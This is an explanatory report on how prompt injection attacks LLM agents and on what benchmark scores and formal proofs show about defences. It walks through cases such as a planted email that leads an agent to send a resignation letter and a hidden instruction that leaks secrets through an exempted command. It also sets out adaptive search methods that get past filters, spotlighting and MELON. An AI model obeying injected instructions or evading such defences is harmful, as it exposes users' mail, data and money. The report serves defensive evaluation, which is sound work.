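# Benchmark results and formal proofs as evidence that LLM agents resist prompt injection

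## Prompt injection and two kinds of security claim

An LLM agent is a language model that works on a user's task by calling tools, which are functions that send mail, read files, fetch web pages or move money. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The term dates from 2022. In the direct form, the attacker is the person typing to the model, while in the indirect form, a third party plants the instructions in an email, web page or shared document that someone else's agent will open. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect form, which Microsoft (2025) counts among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerability reports it receives.

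Companies that deploy agents can choose among many defences, and the evidence for these is either a benchmark score or a formal proof. A benchmark is a fixed collection of simulated tasks and attacks. ARoof of this kind shows that the software around the model cannot perform certain actions. Neither quite shows that a defence stops prompt injection, though a buyer can easily read both that way.

### The agent loop

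*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes the cycle on which most agents run. An application passes the user's request to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs either a plain-language answer or a structured request for a tool call. The model executes nothing itself, and the application decides whether to run the call. If the application runs it, it appends the result to the conversation history and passes the whole history back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. At every turn, the application flattens the history (the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, earlier calls and their results) into a single string of text.

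The same paper gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. Normally, the model requests a call that reads the mailbox, the application appends the emails to the history, and the model writes a summary and requests a call that sends it. But suppose one of the emails comes from an outsider and contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an address the outsider controls. This instruction enters the history in the same turn as the genuine project news, and the model may next request a call that forwards the message instead of one that sends the summary. Nothing in the bare loop prevents this, since the task needs the mail tool anyway and the call is well formed.

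This has a close parallel in a real product. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, built with reinforcement learning, that the company uses to look for exploits in its browser agent. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* recounts an internal demonstration in which the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, but it came across the planted email and sent a resignation email to the user's CEO instead.

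### Why text in an email can take over

Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database cannot interpret the text as a command, whatever it contains. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get an equivalent. David C points out that a model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens so far, and has no inherent distinction between instructions and data.

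Applications add separators and role labels to the history to mark which text came from the user and which from a tool. These help somewhat, but the model still processes the whole context as one sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe the weakness as a failure to separate trusted and untrusted text *reliably*. That qualifier seems right, because models often do ignore the hostile email.

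A model that never obeyed instructions in tool results would fail at a good deal of legitimate work. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list. The items are instructions in a tool result, and the user wants the agent to carry them out.

Whether a defence works therefore depends on what we assume the attacker can do. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker controls, sees and wants, and of what the defender trusts. If we apply Costa and colleagues' threat model to the email assistant, the defender trusts the user's request, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the choice of language model. The attacker can write incoming mail and can observe the effects of some tool calls, such as a message arriving in the attacker's own inbox. The attacker wants to obtain the contents of the mailbox or to have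 some action taken in the user's name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, makes no assumptions about the language model's behaviour and trusts only the machinery that confines it. This stricter threat model therefore covers a language model that somebody secretly tampered with during training, which Costa and colleagues' threat model does not.

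### Four families of defence

Surveys classify the defences differently. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts them by where in the agent loop they intervene, while *PVDetector* (2026) first separates prevention from detection. Wang and colleagues place 41 published defences at three levels: 18 act on the model's input or output text, 7 on the model itself and 16 on the execution of its actions. Four families of defence recur across these schemes.

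Prompt-level marking, such as Microsoft's Spotlighting, wraps or transforms the untrusted text, for instance with special delimiters, and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside it. Filters use a separate classifier or language model to screen each incoming email and remove or flag suspected injections. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it prioritizes the user's instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. System-level constraints use a runtime monitor, which is ordinary software outside the model, to allow or deny each tool call according to a policy, such as "no mail to outside addresses once the agent has read mail from outsiders".

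Marking, filtering and training all aim to keep the model from requesting the bad call, while the monitor blocks the call after the model requests it. A filter's detection rate and a monitor's record of denied calls therefore measure different things, and Syed and colleagues caution against comparing results across layers directly. Companies combine these layers. Microsoft advises developers to expect some attacks to succeed and design accordingly, and Fortune (2025) reported a statement in which OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

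### What each claim asserts

A benchmark claim has the form "the attack succeeded in *k* of these *n* tested cases." The fraction *k*/*n* is the attack success rate (ASR). For example, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supplies 629 such cases, with code that checks whether the attacker reached the goal.

For the email assistant, a tester might build a simulated mailbox, write 200 hostile emails, run the defended assistant once on each and check the outbox for anything addressed to the attacker. If four emails get through, the claim is that 4 of 200 attacks succeeded in this test, an ASR of 2%. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the count is wrong, perhaps because the checking code looked only at the outbox and missed a leak through a calendar invitation. A 201st email that gets through would not refute the claim, but it would weaken the inference a buyer has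 probably drawn from the score, that the defence holds against hostile emails in general.

A proof claim has a different form: if assumptions *S* hold, no attacker in class *A* can make event *E* happen. For the assistant, the letters could stand for the following.

- *A* is anyone who can choose the text of incoming emails, but who cannot alter the user's request or the monitor's settings.
- *E* is the sending of a message to an address outside the company after the assistant has read mail from an outsider.
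- *S* includes that every tool call passes through the monitor, and that the mail system correctly marks which messages come from outsiders.

The argument for such a claim doesn't depend on the wording of the emails, because whatever the model requests, the monitor checks the recipient and the state of the session and denies the call. The conclusion therefore covers emails that nobody has written yet, which no amount of testing could do. The claim is also more fragile in one respect, because a single email, however odd, that brings about *E* while everything in *S* is true would refute it and show that the proof contains an error.

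A leak can also happen because something in *S* was false. For example, an engineer might have added a second mail tool and forgotten to route it through the monitor. The attacker then gets the mailbox even though the theorem is still true.

The choice of *E* deserves as much suspicion as the assumptions. The claim above does not rule out a hostile email distorting the summary that the manager receives, because sending mail to the manager is allowed. Costa and colleagues deliberately accept this in one of their policies, which requires that the recipient come from a trusted context but lets the body of the message depend on untrusted text, so a false delivery date in the summary does not violate it. The claim could also hold for an assistant that doesn't work. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, judges an agent by whether it leaks anything that the same agent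 with an injection-proof model would not, and notes that a monitor denying every call trivially passes this test, so a separate check is needed to confirm that the summary still goes out.

### The average case and the worst case

An attack success rate (ASR) averages over cases the benchmark's designers chose, counting each case once, but a real attacker chooses which email to send. If four of 200 emails work, an attacker who finds one of the four can keep sending it, and the success rate will then be close to 100% if the model behaves consistently.

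An attacker who cannot tell which emails work can still try many. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred would succeed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, so the probability may be higher if the attacker learns from failures, or lower if the attempts all share a feature that the defence catches. Failures may also reveal the attacker, which is why David C recommends logging failed tool calls.

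The average also doesn't measure severity. An injection that forwards a lunch invitation and one that forwards a password reset each add one to *k*. David C defines the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For an assistant that can read and send all of a user's mail, that worst case is very bad. Dongol states that benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds.

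The average still has some use. A fall from 40% to 2% on the same cases is some evidence that attackers now need to work harder. A score over generic texts also gives a fairly good estimate of the risk from an attacker who sends one generic text to thousands of companies without studying any of them. But it misleads a buyer who uses it to predict what happens when an attacker wants one particular mailbox and is willing to work on it for a week.

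### Deterministic, secure by design, proved

A deterministic defence is not necessarily secure by design, and designers can call a defence secure by design without having proved anything about it.

In the plain sense, a deterministic defence always makes the same decision on the same input. Microsoft uses the word more strictly, for a defence whose design can guarantee that a particular attack fails, and contrasts it with a probabilistic defence, which only makes the attack less likely to succeed. Repeatability alone does not provide that guarantee. A filter that deletes every email containing a certain phrase is repeatable, but an attacker can get around it by rewording, which is why David C is wary of lists of blocked phrases. Turning off the randomness in a language model does not help much either, because the model can still request a prohibited action when the attacker changes the input,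 as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes.

The same paper describes a vulnerability in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The product required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but its developers had mistakenly exempted a network diagnostic command. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to leak secrets through that command. The product applied the exemption consistently, so the leak resulted from a mistake in the rule itself.

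Calling a system "secure by design" is a claim that its structure prevents a dangerous action, without relying on catching each attempt. Requiring the user's approval before any email goes out can still leave that action possible. Dongol analysed an agent in which each approval permits the next outgoing message, whatever it contains. Suppose the user approves a reply, but before the agent sends it, the model follows instructions in a hostile email and sends private data to the attacker. That message uses up the approval, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted. This design fails Dongol's criterion. He also considered a version in which the user approves the exact text. Against the injection he modelled, an attacker who sees only the messages and their order learns nothing beyond what an injection-proof agent would reveal, but one who can also time the messages learns whether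 the private data happens to equal the approved reply.

"Proved" means that someone has written down *A*, *E* and *S* for a mathematical model of the system and derived the conclusion. In a machine-checked proof, a program such as Isabelle/HOL has verified every step. A proof is possible even if the system is not deterministic. Cryptographic protocols, for example, depend on random keys, and their proofs bound the attacker's chances. A proof mainly adds precision to a plausible design, because the designer has to state the claim exactly enough to reveal a flaw like the one in the approval scheme.

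*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the user and the company intended. A proof of enforcement does not establish this either. Suppose the manager in the example is a contractor with an outside address. The rule against outside mail prevents the assistant from sending the summary, and the proof holds. If the company then adds an exception for the contractor's whole domain, a proof about the amended rule also holds, but anyone with an account at that domain can now receive the mailbox's contents.

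## What a score on a fixed-attack benchmark measures

Most published defences against prompt injection come with a score from AgentDojo or a similar benchmark. According to *AutoDojo*, researchers typically run the defence against the benchmark's fixed attacks, which are written in advance and not adapted to the defence, and report a single overall attack success rate (ASR). What a buyer can infer from that number depends on what the benchmark's code counts as a successful attack and which attackers its cases represent.

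### How AgentDojo scores an agent

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace (email, calendar and cloud drive), a Slack account, a travel agency and an online bank. Each environment has a state, a collection of data objects such as an inbox or a calendar, which the agent reads and changes by calling tools. For example, if the agent sends an email, it appears in the simulated mailbox. Some fields in the state are placeholders where a tester can insert an injection.

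| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The user tasks range from counting a day's appointments to jobs that need 18 tool calls in a row. The attacker goals include sending a colleague a phishing link, emailing a security code to the attacker and transferring as much money as possible. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives the 629 cases.

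Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which the software uses to find the placeholders that the agent will read during the task. It inserts the injection there, runs the agent until it finishes, and compares the state before and after. One function checks whether the agent did what the user wanted, and a second checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote both checks as ordinary code because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

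These checks yield three metrics:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task despite the injection, with no harmful side effects.
- *Targeted ASR* is the ASR in the usual sense, taken over the same 629 cases.

ASR means little without the other two metrics. In the 2024 tests, Command-R+ had an ASR of 0.95% but completed only about 25% of the user tasks when not under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when they try to follow the injected instructions.

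### Scores from 2024 and from 2026

Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models with one attack text, a message that posed as an urgent note from the user. The attack success rate was 33.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the highest benign utility (78%). Against GPT-4o, it was 47.7% in one of the paper's tables and 57.7% in another, for what seems to be the same attack. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, but one goal in the travel environment never succeeded. That goal required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal data, and the agent often did only one.

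They also tried several defences on GPT-4o. The most effective was a tool filter, where the model chooses the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted content. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. Many user tasks only require reading, so the filter removes the tools for sending or paying that the attacker needs. But in 17% of cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

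Two years later, the scores are close to zero. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models, most of them released in 2026, on AgentDojo's own attacker goals with no added defence. With one attempt per case, the attack success rate was 0.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest rate of the seven, at 2.2%. Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained by its developers to resist injections, scored 1.6%, no better than most of the general-purpose models.

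The 48% and 1% figures are not directly comparable, because Gong and colleagues inserted the attacker's instruction without the persuasive message that Debenedetti and colleagues had wrapped around it. That message made a large difference in 2024, when three plainer wordings succeeded against GPT-4o in only 3.7% to 5.7% of cases. The models have probably improved, but some of the apparent improvement comes from a weaker attack. The two papers also count different things. Gong and colleagues score each place in a task where the agent read the injection, and judging from the percentages, there were only about 130 such places per model.

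Defences have also reduced attack success rates (ASRs) to zero or nearly zero. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, built a "sanitizer", a language model that receives the user's task and rewrites each tool result to remove suspected instructions. With GPT-4o as the agent, the ASR on AgentDojo was 0.00% and benign utility was 74%, compared with 83% without a defence. They list published ASRs of 0.47% for the defence PromptArmor and 0.00% for CaMeL, a system-level design. Their sanitizer is little more than a short prompt, and they concluded from its success that the existing benchmarks are too easy.

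### How much a zero rules out

Suppose a defence stops all 629 attacks. If the cases are independent draws and the true ASR is *p*, the probability that no attack succeeds is (1 − *p*)⁶²⁹. This falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/629), or about 0.48%. Any higher ASR would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests, so 0.48% is the 95% upper bound. For *n* cases with no successes, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

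But the cases aren't independent draws, because the benchmark builds them by crossing a short list of goals with a longer list of tasks. The goal of emailing out a security code appears in 40 cases, one for each Workspace task. If a model refuses to send security codes to strangers whatever else it is doing, those 40 cases amount to one observation that the tester has made 40 times. The bound changes a lot with the choice of unit:

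| Unit treated as an independent draw | Number of units | 95% upper bound on ASR after zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of user task and attacker goal | 629 | 0.5% |
| User task | 97 | 3.0% |
| Attacker goal | 27 | 10.5% |
| Wording of the attack | 1 | 95% |

The right bound for any given defence probably lies between those in the first and third rows. Survey statisticians describe this partial dependence with a correlation *ρ* between members of the same cluster. For *N* cases in clusters of size *m*, the effective number of independent cases is roughly *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). AgentDojo's goals have about 23 cases each on average, so even a modest *ρ* of 0.2 reduces 629 cases to about 115 and raises the bound to 2.6%. *ρ* can't be estimated from a run with no successes, but the 2024 results suggest that it is well above zero, because attacks with one goal never succeeded while attacks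 in one environment succeeded 92% of the time.

The published error margins don't account for this clustering. Debenedetti and colleagues give GPT-4o's benign utility as 69.0%, plus or minus 3.6 points, which is the margin the usual formula gives for 629 independent trials. But there are only 97 user tasks, and with 97 trials the margin would be about 9 points. The error ranges of several models that appear separate in the table would then overlap.

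Even the most favourable bound, 0.5% per attempt, offers little reassurance when an attacker can try repeatedly. By the previous section's arithmetic, 1,000 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and about 140 attempts give an even chance. At 10.5% per attempt, 27 attempts give a 95% chance. A thousand emails is a small mailing, and an attacker can spread it over a thousand companies that use the same assistant.

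Gong and colleagues also report how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, each with a different attacker goal, which provides a little data on how far real attempts depart from independence. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 0.8% for one attempt to 2.3% for three, almost exactly what independence predicts. Kimi K3 stayed at 1.5%, while GLM-5.3 rose from 0.7% to 4.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash from zero to 1.5%. Each percentage reflects so few successes that these differences may be noise, but Gemini's result does show that a rate of zero for one attempt can become nonzero with only two more.

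### Attacks outside the sample

All of these bounds assume that future attacks come from the same source as the test cases, and this assumption matters more than independence. Let *D* be the process that generates the benchmark's injections and *W* the set of all injections that work on a particular agent. The test estimates the probability that an injection from *D* is in *W*. That probability can be tiny, or exactly zero, even when *W* contains millions of texts. A real attacker chooses what to send, and searches for a member of *W* rather than sampling from *D*.

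An email assistant might ignore every injection except those signed with the name of the user's sister. If no benchmark case has that signature, the measured attack success rate is zero. It would still be zero after a million more cases from the same generator, and the upper bound on the success rate for such cases would shrink to 0.0003%. Yet an attacker who tried the sister's name would succeed every time. Adding cases of the same kind makes the estimate for that kind more precise but provides no evidence about other kinds, so a benchmark score cannot bound what such an attacker can do, however large the sample.

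The last row of the table above shows this problem in practice. A typical AgentDojo run uses one wording for all 629 cases, so its sample size for wording is one. If Debenedetti and colleagues had tried only the plainest of their four wordings, they would have reported an ASR of 3.7% for GPT-4o instead of about 50%. The same message was also about half as effective when it addressed GPT-4o by a different model's name.

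The choice of attacker goals matters in the same way, as Gong and colleagues showed with their benchmark, NTBench. In AgentDojo, the attacker's goal usually has nothing to do with the user's request. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to set up a recurring payment, and the attacker tries to make it change the account password. A model could learn to reject such injections simply because they are off-topic. Gong and colleagues therefore wrote "near-target" injections, where the attacker wants an outcome close to the legitimate one, such as a recurring payment of 51 instead of 50.

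To make these, they took the benchmark's correct next step for each task and had a language model propose altered versions, along with instructions that ask for them. They discarded proposals that the simulated tools could not execute or that a test model did not carry out when told to. Three human experts then audited 150 of the surviving agent targets of each type. By majority vote, they judged 98% of the "incorrect" targets to be errors and 92% of the "harmful" ones to be harmful. Every model faced the same three injections per case, none of them adapted to that model. For the "incorrect" targets, the table gives the share of cases in which at least one of the three injections succeeded.

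| Model | AgentDojo, original goals | AgentDojo, near-target | AgentDyn, original goals | AgentDyn, near-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 6.3% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 1.0% | 43.4% |
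| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 0.0% | 35.3% |

For three of the models, attacks with the original goals of AgentDyn, a newer test set, succeeded 0.0% of the time, while attacks with near-target goals in the same environments succeeded 16.5% to 41.0% of the time. Even the looser of the bounds calculated above does not hold for near-target attacks on these models. Attacks with harmful targets succeeded less often than near-target attacks, at 2.8% to 12.8% on AgentDojo, but still more often than attacks with the original goals for every model.

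There are three reasons to discount the size of the gap. A near-target attack counts as successful when the agent requests the specified tool call with the right key arguments, whereas an original attack must change the environment's state. The model that wrote the near-target injections also saw the user's request and the correct answer, which a stranger sending an email usually would not. Finally, a payment that is off by one is a much smaller loss than a changed password. The comparison does not show that an attacker with a fixed aim, such as obtaining the password, would do better with near-target attacks, and Gong and colleagues leave that question open.

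### Faults in the tests

Bugs in a benchmark can distort its scores. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo injections overwrite content that the user's task needs. For example, when the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the injection can replace the bill's items and amounts. The agent then cannot complete the task even if it ignores the attacker, and the benchmark records this as a loss of utility under attack.

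They also found checks that were too strict. In one Slack task, the agent has to summarise an article and send the summary to a particular person. The check requires that person's inbox to gain exactly one message, so an agent that sends the correct summary and a second message fails.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the injections so that they no longer destroyed necessary content, and rewrote the checks to test what the agent had achieved. For GPT-4o without a defence, utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%, while the attack success rate (ASR) barely changed, from 34.2% to 34.3%. The original benchmark had therefore understated agents' utility under attack, and some of the utility that defences seemed to lose was never attainable. The flaws seem to have had little effect on published ASRs, at least for this model and attack.

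Agent Security Bench, another widely used test set, fared much worse. It counts an attack as successful when the agent calls a tool that belongs to the attacker. But its code added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection for each step, whether or not the agent had chosen them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent make its own selection from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. An agent could also get a full utility score by calling every available tool. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise people to stop using the benchmark's numbers and those of InjecAgent, an older benchmark that doesn't measure utility.

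The overall ASR also depends on how one averages across environments. The 34.2% above is the unweighted mean of the ASRs in the four environments, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues pooled all cases, which gives larger environments more weight. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a later version of AgentDojo with 949 cases, 560 of them from Workspace if the other three environments kept their original size. Workspace also had by far the lowest ASR, at 11.6%, so pooling the same runs would lower the overall ASR to about 23%.

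Version and set-up also vary between papers. *SecPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to resist injections, ran AgentDojo version 1.2.1 with a defence that repeats the user's request, while Gong and colleagues ran version 1.2.2 with no added defence. Both results could be called AgentDojo scores, so to compare two products meaningfully, a buyer needs to know the version, the attack text, the underlying model and the averaging method.

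### What newer test sets add

*AgentDyn* (2026) keeps AgentDojo's design of user tasks, attacker goals, tools and environments, but makes the tasks open-ended, so the agent cannot plan every step before it starts. Its three environments cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and the legitimate task may depend on information or instructions from outside sources. These tasks reveal weaknesses in defences that look better than they are on AgentDojo. A tool filter has to choose tools before the agent has found out which ones it needs, and a filter that strips out anything resembling an instruction will remove text the agent needs. Debenedetti and colleagues had themselves identified the lack of such tasks as a gap in AgentDojo.

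The same statistical limits apply to AgentDyn, however. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes how it, too, crosses user tasks with attacker goals inside each environment. It has 28 goals and 560 cases, so a perfect score gives an upper bound of 0.5% if the unit is the case, or 10.1% if it is the goal. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) compared the designs of several of these benchmarks and noted that AgentDyn tailors only some of its attacks to the task. AgentDyn also does not require attacks that unfold over several connected steps, and it runs agents in the benchmark's own loop instead of in a released product. The last point matters to a company buying such a product, because the product's own prompts, permissions and tool handling may make it safer or more vulnerable than the bare model.

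DTap mainly adds a wider range of test environments. *AutoDojo* describes it as more than fifty simulated environments in fourteen domains, which imitate widely used systems such as Google Workspace, PayPal and Slack, so a company could find a test that somewhat resembles its own software. DTap also includes a red-teaming agent, a program that searches for attacks, but this program focuses on the software that runs the tested agent rather than on defences a company might add. As with AgentDojo, the score depends on which parts the tester runs. *SecPO*, for instance, left out the macOS and Windows domains and used DTap's own judge to decide which attacks succeeded.

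*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), by contrast, uses very small tests and precise definitions. It defines three security games, a form borrowed from cryptography in which an adversary tries to cause a specified event under fixed rules. In one game, a document contains an instruction to output a certain marker. In another, the agent sees records belonging to two customers and must not reveal a secret string from the wrong customer's records. In the third, a tool result contains an instruction to select a forbidden action.

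AgentSecBench pairs each attack with a control, which is the same request without the hostile content. The "adversarial advantage" is the rate of violations under attack minus the rate on the controls. This guards against counting errors that the agent would have made anyway, which a plain ASR includes. Gong and colleagues use attack-free runs for the same purpose. In AgentSecBench's 576 runs, no control produced a violation, so the advantage equaled the ASR.

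Alpay and Alpay also record whether a defence removed the forbidden string before the model saw it, which they call closing the channel. They write the overall risk as

*R* = *q* · *p*(open) + (1 − *q*) · *p*(closed),

where *q* is the probability that the channel stays open and the two *p* terms are the violation rates in each situation. This separates a claim about the model's behaviour from a claim about the surrounding software. If a defence leaves the string visible and the model ignores it, the good result depends on that model. If the software deletes the string, anyone can verify the deletion without knowing anything about the model.

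Marking untrusted text with delimiters closed no channels, and its average ASR was 43.8%, against 37.5% with no defence. A defence that removed records belonging to the wrong customer prevented every leak in the game about customer secrets, but the attack succeeded every time in the game about forbidden actions, which the defence was not designed for. Its average ASR of 33.3%, slightly below the figure for no defence, doesn't show this difference. A combination of filtering and removal closed every channel and allowed no violations.

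These numbers come from very little data, though. Each game had only eight attacks per model. The two models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, are also far smaller than those companies deploy. Zero successes in eight independent attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 31% on the success rate. Alpay and Alpay prove a general bound on the error in the measured advantage, but it also assumes independent pairs. With eight pairs, it allows an error of almost 96 percentage points.

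The scoring also looks only for an exact string, so a model that paraphrased the secret would pass. Alpay and Alpay state that the absence of violations does not certify noninterference, the property that what an observer sees does not depend on the secrets. A violation, however, is conclusive for the case in which it occurs.

### A framework built for new attacks

Debenedetti and colleagues, who built AgentDojo, did not intend a score against fixed attacks to settle whether a defence works. They wrote that it is "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks", for two reasons. First, the injections available in 2024 were generic and not tailored to the model they targeted. Second, even where strong attacks exist, it is very easy to build a defence that stops any specific one but fails against the next.

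They designed the software accordingly, so that a tester can add a new attack without changing the environments or the checks. Each attack is a short function that takes the attacker's goal and returns a text for each placeholder. They also defined a stricter score, which counts a case as a success for the attacker if any attack in a collection works on it. Repeating the user's request after each tool call had cut GPT-4o's ASR to 27.8%, but they judged that this defence was unlikely to withstand an attacker who knew about it.

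A defense that blocks every attack in a fixed set can still fail when the attacks adapt to it. In one 2026 test with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack. It let through 28.0% when *AutoDojo*'s software rewrote the injections based on whether they succeeded.

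## What happens when attackers adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack searches for an injection that works on one particular defended agent, whereas a fixed benchmark attack tries only its initial candidates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the adaptive search as a loop of four steps: propose candidate texts, score them by running them against the agent, select the best, and update the method that generates the next candidates.

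Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, ran such searches against twelve published defences. The reported ASRs had been near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

### Twelve published defences

Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are defences against jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get forbidden material out of the model. Attacks on them succeeded in 98% and 100% of cases, but this is only indirect evidence about prompt injection. The other ten defend against injection. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON each depend on a test that the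 attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The attacks came from four families. Gradient attacks use the target model's parameters to find small changes in wording that make the desired output more likely. These attacks are still unreliable on text, and Nasr and colleagues used them only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a second language model writes an injection and revises it over five rounds, using the target's response and a score each time. Training then adjusts the second model's parameters to favour whatever scored well. The search attack keeps a pool of candidates, and a language model rewrites the promising ones using the results of earlier versions. Another model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no result would not distinguish near misses from complete failures. For the fourth family, human attackers, the researchers held an online contest with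 over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The tests of StruQ and Data Sentinel involved no tools. The attacker had to make the model print a specified phrase in the StruQ test, and switch it from one text-classification task to another in the Data Sentinel test. Both defences failed, but the results for the remaining eight are more relevant to agents because those tests used AgentDojo. The table gives the ASR for AgentDojo's standard fixed attack and then for the search attack, which had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 cases.

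| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
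| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The contrast is sharpest for spotlighting, which lowered the fixed-attack ASR on Meta-SecAlign-70B from 5% to 1%. Under the search, the ASR was 96% without spotlighting and 99% with it. Sandwiching did no better on that model. A company that compared only the two fixed-attack scores would have concluded that spotlighting removed most of the remaining risk, even though it gave no protection against the search.

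In the GPT-5 Mini column, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no added defence, so a defence that had no effect would also have scored perfectly. Spotlighting may have helped a little against the search, which had a success rate of 47% with it and 75% without, although results vary considerably between runs. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a larger budget would break this model too, but they did not show it.

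Human contestants did better than the automated search. On the 29 combinations of model, defence and task that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants collectively in 100%. The best single contestant to try all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most of the contestants' individual submissions failed, and fewer than 1% of those against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting worked.

The results for MELON give some idea of how much secrecy helps a defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the second run produces the same tool call, the call probably came from the injected text, and MELON flags it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, an attacker searching for injections without knowledge of this method succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker that had read the paper and the code succeeded 95% of the time, by finding injections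 that took effect only in the first run.

PIGuard resisted the attacks better than the other filters, but it cut Gemini's benign utility from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL and the tool filter, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the cases they chose. Their results are therefore evidence against marking, filtering and training, but provide little evidence about runtime monitors.

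### Red teams and a public contest

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same pattern on smaller models in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, using full access to the models' parameters to optimise the attack text. The optimised attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. On the agent based on Llama 3 8B, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time with no defence. The optimised text also got past the detectors. One detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks, but it flagged only 1% of the new ones on one agent and 10% on the other. The test used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark with known faults, and someone attacking a commercial agent would not have the model's parameters.

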